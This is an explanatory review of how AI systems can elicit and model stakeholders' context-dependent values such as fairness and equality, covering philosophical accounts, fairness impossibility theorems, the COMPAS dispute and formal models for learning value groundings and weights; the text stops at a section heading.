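# How AI systems can learn what stakeholders value: eliciting context-dependent preferences such as fairness and equality

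## What it means to learn stakeholders' values

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to decide who gets a loan, a hospital bed, a school place or food aid. These decisions depend on values such as fairness, equality and safety, and the people affected disagree about what those values require and how much each should count. Value acquisition, which many papers call value inference, is the whole process by which an AI system obtains people's views on these values in a form it can compute with. It is part of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave according to human values.

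Stakeholders are all the people who use a system, run it or are affected by it. For a school assignment system, they are the officials who run it, the parents who fill in its forms, and the children, who do neither but are affected by where it places them.

Researchers use the field's terms loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. This section therefore goes through the basic terms carefully.

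### Values and choices

A value is an abstract standard, such as fairness or safety, that a person uses to justify choices and opinions. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) use nearly this definition, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*.

A preference between two options is different from the value behind it. Suppose a town asks its residents about a subsidy for solar panels. One resident supports it for the sake of sustainability, another because it will lower the energy bill. Both prefer the subsidy, so a count of votes doesn't show their different reasons. But if the panels turn out to cost more than they save, the second resident loses the reason to support them, while the first does not.

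Real answers show the same ambiguity. Liscio and colleagues use a 2020 survey for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices in writing. Four annotators labeled the values behind these explanations. For the policy of letting residents arrange things themselves, they labeled self-determination 305 times, cooperation 131 times and cost-effectiveness 85 times.

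One value can also support opposite choices. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it out of concern for the community because it provides jobs, while another opposes it out of the same concern because of the pollution.

Inferring a value from a choice takes extra information, which much of AI training doesn't use. A common method fits a numerical reward to people's judgements of a system's behaviour. As *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, such rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values. A system could copy its users' choices very well without showing whether fairness or cost motivated them.

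All of this describes what people value, so recording that a group ranks cost above fairness does not imply that they are right to do so.

### Value systems

A value preference is the importance that a person gives to one value relative to others, and a person's full set of value preferences is a value system. Liscio and colleagues write it as a pair ⟨V, R⟩, where V is a non-empty set of values and R is a ranking of them. If a and b are two values in V, then a ⪰ b means that the person ranks a at least as high as b. The ranking must have these properties:

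- It is reflexive: every value ranks level with itself.
- It is transitive: whoever puts safety above fairness and fairness above cost also puts safety above cost.
- It is total: the person can compare any two values, though the result may be a tie.

Totality is the doubtful assumption, because some people may find two values incomparable. The paper acknowledges this but keeps the assumption, mainly because incomplete rankings are hard to combine fairly.

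A ranking also leaves out how much more one value matters than another. Someone who cares slightly more about fairness than cost has the same R as someone who cares far more about fairness. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, instead give each value a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. They also record a table of the person's own ratings of how well each option serves each value, which R does not contain.

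In one example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. They rate each option on power, tradition and safety, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The second friend thinks he drives badly, so he rates the private car 3 and car sharing 5 on safety. He gives the same ratings on tradition because he is used to sharing. On power, he rates the private car 6 and car sharing 2. He gives power and tradition a weight of 0.2 each and safety a weight of 0.6.

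Multiplying each of his ratings by its weight and adding the results gives car sharing 4.4 and the private car 3.6. If he kept his ratings but used the first friend's weights (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), the private car would win by 4.2 to 3.8. The first friend rates the private car 7 and car sharing 1 on every value, so only a change in ratings, not weights, could alter that friend's choice.

The ratings are a simple case of grounding, the rule that defines a value in a given context so that a machine can compute it.

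### The three steps of value acquisition

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the process into steps that much later work has adopted:

1. Identification finds the values that are relevant to a decision context.
2. Estimation works out how each stakeholder ranks those values.
3. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one or a few that stand for the group.

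To help identify values, psychologists and ethicists have drawn up general lists of human values, but the 2023 framework treats these as too generic for practical use. It favours context-specific values, which people define for a particular context and which apply there. For example, one value in the Frisian energy survey was "nature and landscape", which centred on preserving the Frisian landscape and would be of little use to a bank deciding on loans.

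Estimating people's values starts from what they do and how they justify it. Liscio and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with a consultation on COVID-19 rules, in which software infers that a participant called Amber has a value system far from that of society as a whole. The list of values may lack one that she holds, the software may have misread her behaviour or combined everybody's rankings badly, or Amber may simply disagree with most people. The output looks the same in all these cases, so Liscio and colleagues propose that the software go back to Amber and ask her.

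Aggregating people's ratings can produce a judgement that none of them holds. On power, the four friends rated the private car and car sharing 7 and 1, 6 and 2, 2 and 6, and 1 and 7, which average to 4 and 4. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues address this by searching for several agreements at once. Each person states how far they are willing to move, and the method forms groups whose shared ratings and weights stay within every member's limits.

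Choosing a rule for combining value systems is also a moral decision. A utilitarian rule keeps the result close to the majority, while an egalitarian rule minimises the distance between the result and the person furthest from it. This protects minorities, but a single false report can shift the result considerably. Tzeng and Dignum are therefore right to call aggregation a normative problem and not merely an optimisation problem.

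Researchers disagree about where grounding belongs in this scheme. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the three steps omit it, because none of them determines how far a given decision serves a given value. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues read the second step, estimation, more broadly, to include people's interpretations. The difference matters because a method that estimates only priorities must get the meaning of "fair" from elsewhere, most likely from the designer.

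### Meaning and weight

A context is the domain and situation of a decision, for example pretrial release or skin cancer diagnosis. Context can change how much weight a person gives a value. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety, for instance, may reverse the order during a pandemic. Context can also change what a value means. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) note in *Value Change and Technological Design* that people understand justice sometimes as equal outcomes and sometimes as equal opportunities, which may lead to unequal outcomes.

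An invented case shows the difference between the two. A popular school has one place left and two applicants. One has an older sister at the school, and the other lives in a neighbourhood whose schools have the lowest test results. Three parents judge the case by two values, equity and continuity. Continuity favours keeping siblings together.

| Parent | What equity requires | Weight of equity | Weight of continuity | Who should get the place |
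|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | All families apply on the same terms | 0.7 | 0.3 | The sibling |
| Ben | Children from badly served areas go first | 0.7 | 0.3 | The child from the badly served area |
| Cleo | Children from badly served areas go first | 0.3 | 0.7 | The sibling |

Ada and Ben give equity the same weight but disagree about what it means. Ada's definition doesn't favor either child, so she decides by continuity. Ben and Cleo agree on what equity means but give it different weights. Ada and Cleo choose the same child, so a system that asked them only this question would group them together, even though they differ on both the meaning and the weight of equity. The system could tell them apart by also asking which child they would choose if there were no older sister. Cleo would choose the child from the badly served area, while Ada would draw lots.

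San Francisco's public school district had to settle the same questions in practice. From 2011 it used an algorithm that let families rank any school in the city, which is equity as open choice. When a school had too many applicants, siblings of current pupils had first priority, followed by children from neighbourhoods with the lowest test results. The district therefore put continuity above equity in the second sense.

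In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) examined the applications of 4,594 kindergartners from 2017. Among children eligible for the neighbourhood priority, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But the eligible children enrolled, on average, in schools where 45.0% of third graders met the state's expectations in English, compared with 57.2% for everyone else. The priority therefore worked very well if equity means getting what one asked for, but fell short if it means reaching a well-resourced school. As Robertson et al. acknowledge, test results are only a rough stand-in for resources.

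The rankings themselves may be part of the explanation. One parent without a car told the researchers that a suggested school, three blocks uphill, was out of reach for a kindergartner with special needs. A family in that position may list the school it can get to, and the algorithm then treats the list as what the family wants. We can't tell from the interviews how common this was, because there were only 13 of them, with too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge.

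It is not always clear whether a value's meaning or its weight has changed. Car designers once concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers and have gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. Van der Weij and colleagues present this as a change of priority between two kinds of safety, but note that it could equally be a new specification of a single value, safety. Which description fits depends on how finely the set V divides values, so the choice of values in the first step partly determines whether a later disagreement seems to be about meaning or weight.

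### Fairness as a formula

Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of fairness for systems that predict something about people and act on the prediction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes those below among the most discussed. A "positive" decision or prediction puts a person in the category the system is looking for, such as "will repay the loan".

- Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate.
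- Equalised odds holds when false positive rates and false negative rates are the same for every group.
- Predictive parity holds when a positive prediction is correct equally often in every group.

In the loan example, a false positive is a borrower the system wrongly expected to repay, and a false negative is one it wrongly expected to default. The criteria can conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves this for predictive parity and equal error rates. Chouldechova also warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Each formula is one thing stakeholders might mean by fairness in some context, and we have to find out from them whether they do.

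### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study what stakeholders value in very different ways. Some prove what follows from a set of assumptions, whoever the stakeholders are. Chouldechova's result, for example, needs no survey, but no proof can establish that its assumptions describe actual people. Other researchers use simulations, in which they give an artificial stakeholder a value system and check whether the method being tested recovers it. They know the right answer in advance, which is almost never true in studies of real people, but real people may not choose the way the artificial stakeholder does.

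An experiment changes one thing, such as the domain of a decision, and randomly assigns people to the different versions, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the change. A survey can show how common a view is in a population if the sample resembles that population. Liscio and colleagues (2023) caution that people asked directly about their values often give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match how they act in real life.

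Researchers can use text analysis to look for values in thousands of people's written reasons, but it cannot recover what the writers took for granted and left out. An interviewer can ask about these unstated assumptions, though this risks suggesting the answer. Workshops also let participants argue with one another and reject the options offered. They usually involve few people, and only those with time to spare attend.

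Repeat measurement means asking the same people the same question again. If their answers change although nothing relevant has happened in between, the first round probably did not record a settled value. Stable answers are more reassuring, but they can still be mistaken, since a person who misreads a question once may well misread it the same way a month later.

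## Why fairness and equality mean different things in different domains

The parents in the school example disagreed about what equity requires even though they were judging a single place at one school. Standards can also vary across domains, and the same person may want hospital beds allocated by one standard and jobs by another. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several explanations for this, and which one is right affects how much a system can apply what it learns in one domain to another.

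### Equality of what?

Making people equal in one respect often makes them unequal in another, so anyone who favours equality has to say what should be equal. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen examined three answers. The first is utilitarian. Maximising the sum of everyone's utility, or well-being, normally means dividing a fixed amount so that each person would get the same extra utility from one more unit (equal marginal utility). The second is to equalise each person's total utility. The third, from the philosopher John Rawls, assesses equality by people's shares of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, which he presumes every rational person wants.

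Sen applied these answers to a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. He gives no figures, so suppose there are 100 units of income to divide between them. The other person's utility is the square root of their income, and the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs.

| What is equal | Disabled person's income | Other person's income |
|---|---|---|
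| Marginal utility | 20 | 80 |
| Total utility | 80 | 20 |
| Primary goods (here, income) | 50 | 50 |

The rule in each row treats the two people equally in some sense, but the disabled person's income is four times as high under one rule as under another. Under the utilitarian rule, the disabled person both receives less income and benefits less from each unit of it.

Sen then supposes that the disabled person is cheerful by temperament, or religious, and so has as much total utility as anyone else. A rule of equal total utility now gives them no extra help, although they still can't get around. Sen concludes that all three answers leave out what people are able to do. He proposes equality of basic capabilities, which include moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in community life.

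Needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, as well as with disability. How much these differences matter depends on what is being distributed. For example, body size affects how much food a person needs but not how many votes they should have. Sen adds that the weight of each capability depends on the society, and he offers a focus on capabilities as only a partial guide to equality. Some claims to equality don't rest on well-being, as when a woman demands the same pay as the men around her because she does the same work.

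### A separate rule for each good

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that the social meaning of each good, the understanding of it that a society shares, determines how people should distribute it. Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books (April 1983) lists the rules that Walzer finds in American society: medicine should be distributed by need, punishment and honours by desert, higher education by talent, jobs by the needs of the employer, and wealth by skill and luck in the market.

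Walzer also wants to keep these spheres apart, so that success in one does not bring success in another. A rich person may buy a yacht but not votes. Similarly, a hospital system that ranked patients partly by income would break the rule for medicine even if it treated every income group consistently.

*Local Justice*, a review in the London Review of Books, points out that Walzer denies that principles of justice can apply to a society that rejects them, but does not deny that some other moral principles could. His *Spheres of Justice* therefore allows justice to vary both between goods within a society and between societies that understand the same good differently.

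*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) applies the idea to automated decisions. If different spheres have different logics of fairness, a technical correction that suits one domain may be wrong in another. The paper also notes that most work on fair machine learning assumes that everyone values a given outcome equally. Under that assumption, a loan refusal is the same loss for an applicant with savings as for one without.

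Dworkin's main objection is that Americans do not share the meanings Walzer relies on. The United States pays for medical research and for some care for the old and the poor, while richer people buy much better care. In an exchange with Walzer in The New York Review of Books that July, Dworkin offers three ways to interpret this arrangement. Perhaps medicine should be distributed by the market, and the public programmes are inconsistent exceptions. Perhaps it should be distributed by need, and the advantages of the rich are lapses. Or perhaps justice requires this very compromise.

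Walzer replied that people can disagree within a tradition they share. He said both sides of the American argument over affirmative action connect jobs with talent and performance but interpret the connection differently. Dworkin then asked what makes one interpretation better than another. If it is better because it comes closer to justice, Walzer has appealed to a standard outside the tradition.

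Walzer's letter does not really explain how to allocate a good when people disagree about the right principle, which matters for anyone who surveys stakeholders. If 55% of respondents want to allocate a treatment by need and 45% want to leave it to the market, somebody still has to decide what to do. Dworkin warned that a political theory drawn only from existing conventions would merely mirror a community's agreement and division. A system that only records preferences has the same limitation.

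Fixing each domain separately also has a drawback. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) cautions that solutions to "local" justice problems, in which one policymaker is responsible for one issue such as college admissions, do not generally add up to a just society. A person could narrowly miss a college place, then a job that favours graduates, then a loan that depends on salary. Each decision might follow the right rule for its domain, but the first loss contributes to the later ones, which is what Walzer wanted to prevent.

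### Goals and relationships

In 1975, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed that the principle of fairness a group uses depends on its main goal. He expected groups to use equity, by which he meant reward in proportion to contribution, when their main goal is economic productivity, equality when it is to maintain enjoyable social relations, and need when it is to foster people's development and welfare.

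A family that runs a bakery might use all three rules in one day, paying its members by the hours they worked, dividing the cake at dinner equally, and spending whatever an ill child needs. The people are the same throughout, so on Deutsch's account the rules change because the family's goals change. His account is a hypothesis about what groups tend to do.

The political philosopher David Miller instead ties each principle of justice to a kind of relationship. In a close community such as a family, people owe one another help according to need. In an association that people join for a purpose, such as a firm, they should receive what they deserve for their contribution. As citizens of one state, they are entitled to equal status and equal rights.

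These accounts can give different reasons why the same good is allocated differently. Someone lending money to a sister may consider mainly how badly she needs it, while a bank considers whether she will repay. Miller explains the difference by the relationship between lender and borrower. Walzer would have to say that the money itself means something different in each case, as help from a sibling and as a commercial product from a bank.

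People may disagree about what relationship a public system has with the residents it serves. A resident applying for a city's housing scheme is a citizen, a person in need and perhaps a paying tenant. Calling residents "customers" in a questionnaire could therefore suggest a fairness rule to them before they reach any question about fairness.

### Equal shares in hiring, triage and emergency food

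Equal shares is the simplest rule of equality, and three invented cases show where it works.

An employer with one post and ten applicants can't divide the job between them, so the nearest thing to equal shares is an equal chance, which means a lottery. But a lottery ignores who can do the work, and a bad choice can harm colleagues and customers as well as the employer. Equality still has a place in hiring, in other forms. The employer can judge all applicants by the same criteria, pay the same wage for the same work, and aim for equal hiring rates between groups (demographic parity). Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for it, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

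Medical triage means deciding whom to treat first when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Suppose a ward has four patients and 12 doses of a drug. Two patients will die without six doses each, and the other two will recover without the drug. Dividing the doses equally would give each patient three, and the two who could have been saved would die.

Replacing equality with need solves this case but not every case. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, asks whether those in greatest need should always come first, or whether shares should be proportional to need. If the same ward has three patients who need six doses each, proportional shares give each patient four doses, and all three die. If instead one patient needs 12 doses and two others need six each, putting the greatest need first saves one person, while the same drug could have saved two. A hospital that says it allocates "by need"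 therefore still has to specify which rule it means.

Emergency food is different because a partial share still helps. Suppose a relief worker has 6,000 kilocalories a day for a labourer who needs 2,800, an office worker who needs 2,000 and a child who needs 1,200. Equal shares of 2,000 would cover 71% of the labourer's needs and 167% of the child's. Shares in proportion to need would meet all three people's needs, which fits Sen's remark about body size.

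Even so, the relief worker may have good reason to hand out equal rations. Assessing a thousand people takes time, some will exaggerate their needs, and anyone in the queue can check that the bags are the same size. If most people's needs are similar, equal rations are roughly right, and the worker can add something for those who obviously need more. Equal division on the ward would also have been quick and transparent, but it would have killed people.

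### Why the fairness formulas conflict

Predictive systems raise a related difficulty because the fairness formulas can conflict, as Chouldechova proved. For example, a system might flag people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 100, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags do reoffend (its precision), and it misses 20% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people who won't reoffend in the first group, compared with 5% in the second.

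In the first group, the system correctly flags 40 of the 50 people who will reoffend. Those 40 make up 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. The group also has 50 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 10 in 50, or 20%.

In the second group, it catches 16 of the 20 reoffenders and flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. But this group contains 80 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 4 in 80, or 5%.

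Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Predictive parity holds, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Equalised odds fails, because the false positive rates differ. Demographic parity fails too, since the system flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

The general formula takes three steps. Let N be the size of a group and p its base rate, the share of its members who are actual positives. Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

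1. The group has pN positives, and the system catches pN(1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 80% precision, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing this by the number of actual negatives, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

The result is the equation from which Chouldechova derives her proof:

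FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ. It equals 1 when the base rate is 50% and 0.25 when it is 20%, which is where the fourfold gap comes from. A designer can remove that gap, but a different one then opens:

| What the designer equalises | What differs | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
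| Precision (80%) and miss rate (20%) | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate (20%) and false positive rate (20%) | Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Precision (80%) and false positive rate (5%) | Miss rate | 80% | 20% |

The formula allows all three measures to match across groups in two cases that matter in practice, when the base rates are equal or when precision is 100%. A system with 100% precision never flags anyone wrongly, so its false positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses some positives.

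Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They state these conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% turn out to be positive.
- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
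- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration and balance conflict unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If positives score x on average and negatives score y, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. When the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

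Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can approximately satisfy all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it would still apply if a panel of judges replaced the software.

The theorem leaves open which condition to give up, and the choice depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova analyses a sentencing policy that gives low-risk defendants a short penalty and high-risk defendants a long one. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups differ by the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. In the example above, if the long penalty is 20 months more than the short one, members of the first group who will not reoffend serve an average of three months more than those in the second.

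Some courts and agencies use risk scores to decide who receives support. People flagged by mistake then get extra help, so the same 20% and 5% rates favor the first group. The formulas conflict in the same way in both uses, but different people have grounds for complaint.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) treats the conflict as a reason to reform the method of algorithmic fairness itself. This has some merit, because the proofs take the base rates as given. A policy that reduced the difference in base rates between groups, for example through better services before anyone is arrested, would weaken the conflict, which changing the formula cannot do.

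### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, and among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

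Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, so a high-risk score is about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that it was also well calibrated. Chouldechova checked these claims on ProPublica's data for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants and found that each side was right about its own measure.

The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white defendants. With these rates, the formula shows that if precision and miss rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have had to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

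Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the higher cutoff they preferred. She also noted that, given those base rates, the imbalance must persist at any cutoff where predictive parity holds.

The base rates may not accurately reflect how often each group offends. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as predicting future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A tool could then predict arrests equally reliably in both groups and still overstate one group's offending.

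### Equal benefit for equal desert

Choosing between the criteria would be easier with an account of what each one assumes. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, provide one based on economic models of equality of opportunity. They describe each person by these quantities:

- Circumstance, c: everything that should not affect the outcome, such as race.
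- Desert, d: everything that can justify a better or worse outcome.
- Utility, u: the benefit or harm that the person receives from the decision.

Equality of opportunity holds when equally deserving people have the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances. Formally, F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d) for every level of desert d and every pair of circumstances c and c′, where F(u | c, d) is the distribution of utility among people with circumstance c and desert d. Because the condition applies to distributions, two equally deserving people may still fare differently, as long as their circumstances don't make a good result more likely for one than for the other.

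Equalised odds is a special case of this condition, where c is a person's group, d is the true label (whether they will reoffend), and u is the prediction. The chance of a "yes" fully describes the distribution of a yes-or-no prediction. The condition therefore requires this chance to be the same in every group among people who will not reoffend, which equalises false positive rates. It must also be the same in every group among people who will reoffend, which equalises true positive rates and hence false negative rates.

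Demographic parity follows from a different assumption, that everyone is equally deserving. Group membership is then the only difference left between people, so every group must receive positive predictions at the same rate. Demographic parity may therefore suit a scheme that offers every citizen the same thing, but it seems out of place where people's claims clearly differ.

In skin cancer diagnosis, the true label is a fairly good measure of desert, if desert includes medical need, because a patient who has cancer has a claim to treatment. The prediction is a worse measure of benefit, because the benefit depends on both the prediction and the true label. Treatment helps a patient who has cancer, but someone wrongly diagnosed may undergo a risky operation they don't need.

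In a pretrial decision, both readings are harder to defend. Reading the label as what a person deserves implies that a defendant deserves jail for a crime not yet committed. Yaghini and colleagues suggest that people may also want to consider age and family responsibilities. A week in jail may do far more harm to a single parent than to someone without children, even when the prediction for both is the same.

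Lending falls somewhere in between. An applicant's ability to repay seems relevant to whether they should get the loan, and an unaffordable loan doesn't help them. But repayment also depends on income and family wealth, which a stakeholder might count as circumstance. That stakeholder could accept the equality-of-opportunity condition and still reject equalised odds for loans.

A system designer who picks a fairness formula makes value judgements about desert and utility by default. Yaghini and colleagues instead estimate both from how people compare hypothetical defendants.

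### One principle or many?

All of this variation might come from a single principle, such as doing as much good as possible, with extra weight on the worst off. Food divides easily and part of a ration helps, so under this principle people with similar needs should get roughly equal shares. Part of a course of treatment does not work, so full courses should go to the patients they will save. Jobs should go to capable people because everyone, including the worst off, depends on competent doctors and bus drivers. The same principle could justify avoiding false positives where a flag leads to prison, and missed cases where it leads to treatment.

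On this view, people who divide food one way and jobs another are applying the same idea of fairness to different facts. Dworkin holds a view of this kind. He agrees that conclusions about justice for modern Americans need not apply to the ancient Babylonians, and he explains the difference with general principles that make different features of each society relevant.

A rigorous argument in the philosopher G. A. Cohen's "Facts and Principles" (2003) supports the objection. If a fact supports a principle, Cohen argued, a further principle must explain why. Suppose someone says that medical care should be distributed by need because illness threatens people's lives. The fact about illness supports this rule only if they also believe that people should protect one another's lives. If that belief rests on another fact, a further principle must explain that connection too. Cohen argued that the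 chain must end, since nobody has an infinite series of convictions, and that it ends in a principle that depends on no facts.

The idea that domain rules are basic has a serious problem. Anyone who says that medicine should be distributed by need and jobs by talent should explain the difference, and will probably have to appeal to something general to do so. Even Walzer has a general rule, which is to distribute each good according to its meaning in its society.

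But Cohen's argument does not show that all chains of reasons end in the same principle. A person's reasons about medicine might end in a duty to protect life, while their reasons about pay end in the principle that people deserve the fruits of their work. Neither principle depends on facts, and neither reduces to the other. The argument therefore rules out a morality made up entirely of local rules, but not one with several basic principles that matter in different domains.

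If one principle explains people's judgments of fairness and equality in every domain, a system could learn it in one domain and need only new facts in the next. If there are several principles, the system has to find out which ones people apply in the new domain and how they weigh them.

Comparing people's judgements about hiring with their judgements about medicine cannot decide between the two views, because both predict a difference. A better test would hold the facts fixed and change only the domain. Researchers could ask participants to divide 12 units between two recipients, and tell them how much each recipient has contributed, how badly off each is and how much each unit will help. They would tell half the participants that the units are medicine from a hospital, and the other half that they are bonus payments from an employer.

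Universalists, who hold that one principle of fairness applies in every domain, must predict that people will divide medicine and a bonus the same way when the facts relevant to that principle are the same. If people instead give the medicine to the worse-off recipient and the bonus to the one who contributed more, the domain affects their choices in a way those facts don't explain. Universalists must name the principle and the relevant facts in advance, because otherwise they could always add "what the good means to people" to the list, and no result could count against the theory.

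Such a test is hard to run well because people fill in what a scenario leaves out. They may assume that medicine is more urgent than money regardless of the instructions, so researchers would have to ask participants what they assumed and compare those whose assumptions match. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, expected different fairness criteria to fit people's judgements of crime prediction and skin cancer prediction, but found that demographic parity fitted best in both. The consequences of a wrong prediction also differed between the two scenarios, so this result does not show that people would judge the two domains alike if the facts were the same.

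## Formal models and simulations of learning values from choices

If fairness requires one thing in a hospital and another in a firm, an AI system has to represent what fairness means in each context separately from how much it matters there. Formal models usually represent meaning with a grounding, which scores every option on each value, and importance with a set of weights. Some algorithms can learn both from comparisons and choices, but researchers have tested them mostly on simulated people.

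In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) treats this kind of formal representation as the first of three tasks in building AI that can reason about values. The other two are getting systems to act on those values and to explain their behaviour in terms of them.

### Fairness in a mutual aid app

uHelp is an app that people use to find everyday help among their contacts, such as someone to lend them chairs for a party. Its first community, a group of single mothers, took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A community supporting older people found this unsuitable, because the older people mostly ask for help and don't volunteer. For them, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

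Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent both views in one graph. The word "fairness" is at the top, more specific meanings are below it, and at the bottom are properties that a computer can check:

- p1: a member's requests for help are in proportion to their offers of help.
- p2: a member's requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose them to help.
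- p3: the volunteers have roughly equal numbers of tasks.

The difference between p1 and p2 matters to a member who keeps volunteering but is never picked. Under p2, the app might stop this member from asking for help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts with p2, notices this problem and adds p1.

Each community then rates the importance of every property from −1 (it opposes the property) to 1. In the worked example, the group supporting older people gives 0.9 to p3 and zero to the other two. The single mothers like the newer idea of fairness and add it to their own, so they give 0.8 to p1 and 0.7 to p3.

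Osman and d'Inverno score how well a community lives up to its idea of fairness by multiplying the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then averaging the results. Suppose property p1 has importance 1 and the community half satisfies it (0.5), while property p3 has importance 0.5 and the community almost fully satisfies it (0.9). The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.475.

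Such scores are hard to compare between communities because the formula divides by the number of properties, not by their total importance. This community would score only 0.75 even if it satisfied both properties perfectly, while the group supporting older people could reach 0.9.

A grounding can also be wrong. The formula that Osman and d'Inverno print for p1 requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, so members satisfy it by asking for more help than they offer. This reverses the rule in their text and is presumably a slip, but a system that used the formula would favour such members, and would favour them more strongly the more importance the community attached to fairness. In this framework, stakeholders discuss the abstract concepts and engineers write the properties, so the community might never see the mistake.

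### Learning a grounding from comparisons

A system can learn the properties from examples, so people don't have to write them by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains its method with the example of a driver choosing between two routes. Each route has an efficiency score based on travel time and a sustainability score based on fuel use. Both scores are negative because more time or fuel is worse.

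| | City route | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total, if efficiency has weight 2 and sustainability weight 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, and the city route is more efficient, but the driver still prefers the highway because it saves so much fuel. A ranking of the two values would not have predicted this.

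To learn the scores, the algorithm needs an expert to compare pairs of routes on one value at a time. The expert gives a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first route is, with 0.5 meaning that they are equal. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects this number to the scores A:

y = exp(A(first)) / [exp(A(first)) + exp(A(second))]

In the example, comparing the city route with the highway gives 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. The algorithm then works as follows:

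1. A neural network gives each route an arbitrary score.
2. For a batch of pairs, the algorithm calculates the y that these scores imply.
3. It adjusts the network to bring these numbers closer to the expert's.
4. It repeats this many times, and then does the same for each of the other values.

Asking only which route is more efficient would be easier, but the answer would be the same for an efficiency gap of 0.3 as for a gap of 3. With a gap of 3, the same driver would take the city route. The paper proves that if the network fits the expert's numbers exactly, and a chain of comparisons links all the routes, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. This constant is the same for every route, so it does not change which route is chosen.

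Few experts could say that one route is better "by 0.57", so the paper suggests that they rate each route on a scale and that the formula converts the ratings. But ratings of 5 and 4 on a five-point scale give 0.73, while someone judging the same routes on a ten-point scale might answer 10 and 8, which gives 0.88. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how large a gap the system learns.

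### Learning weights from behaviour

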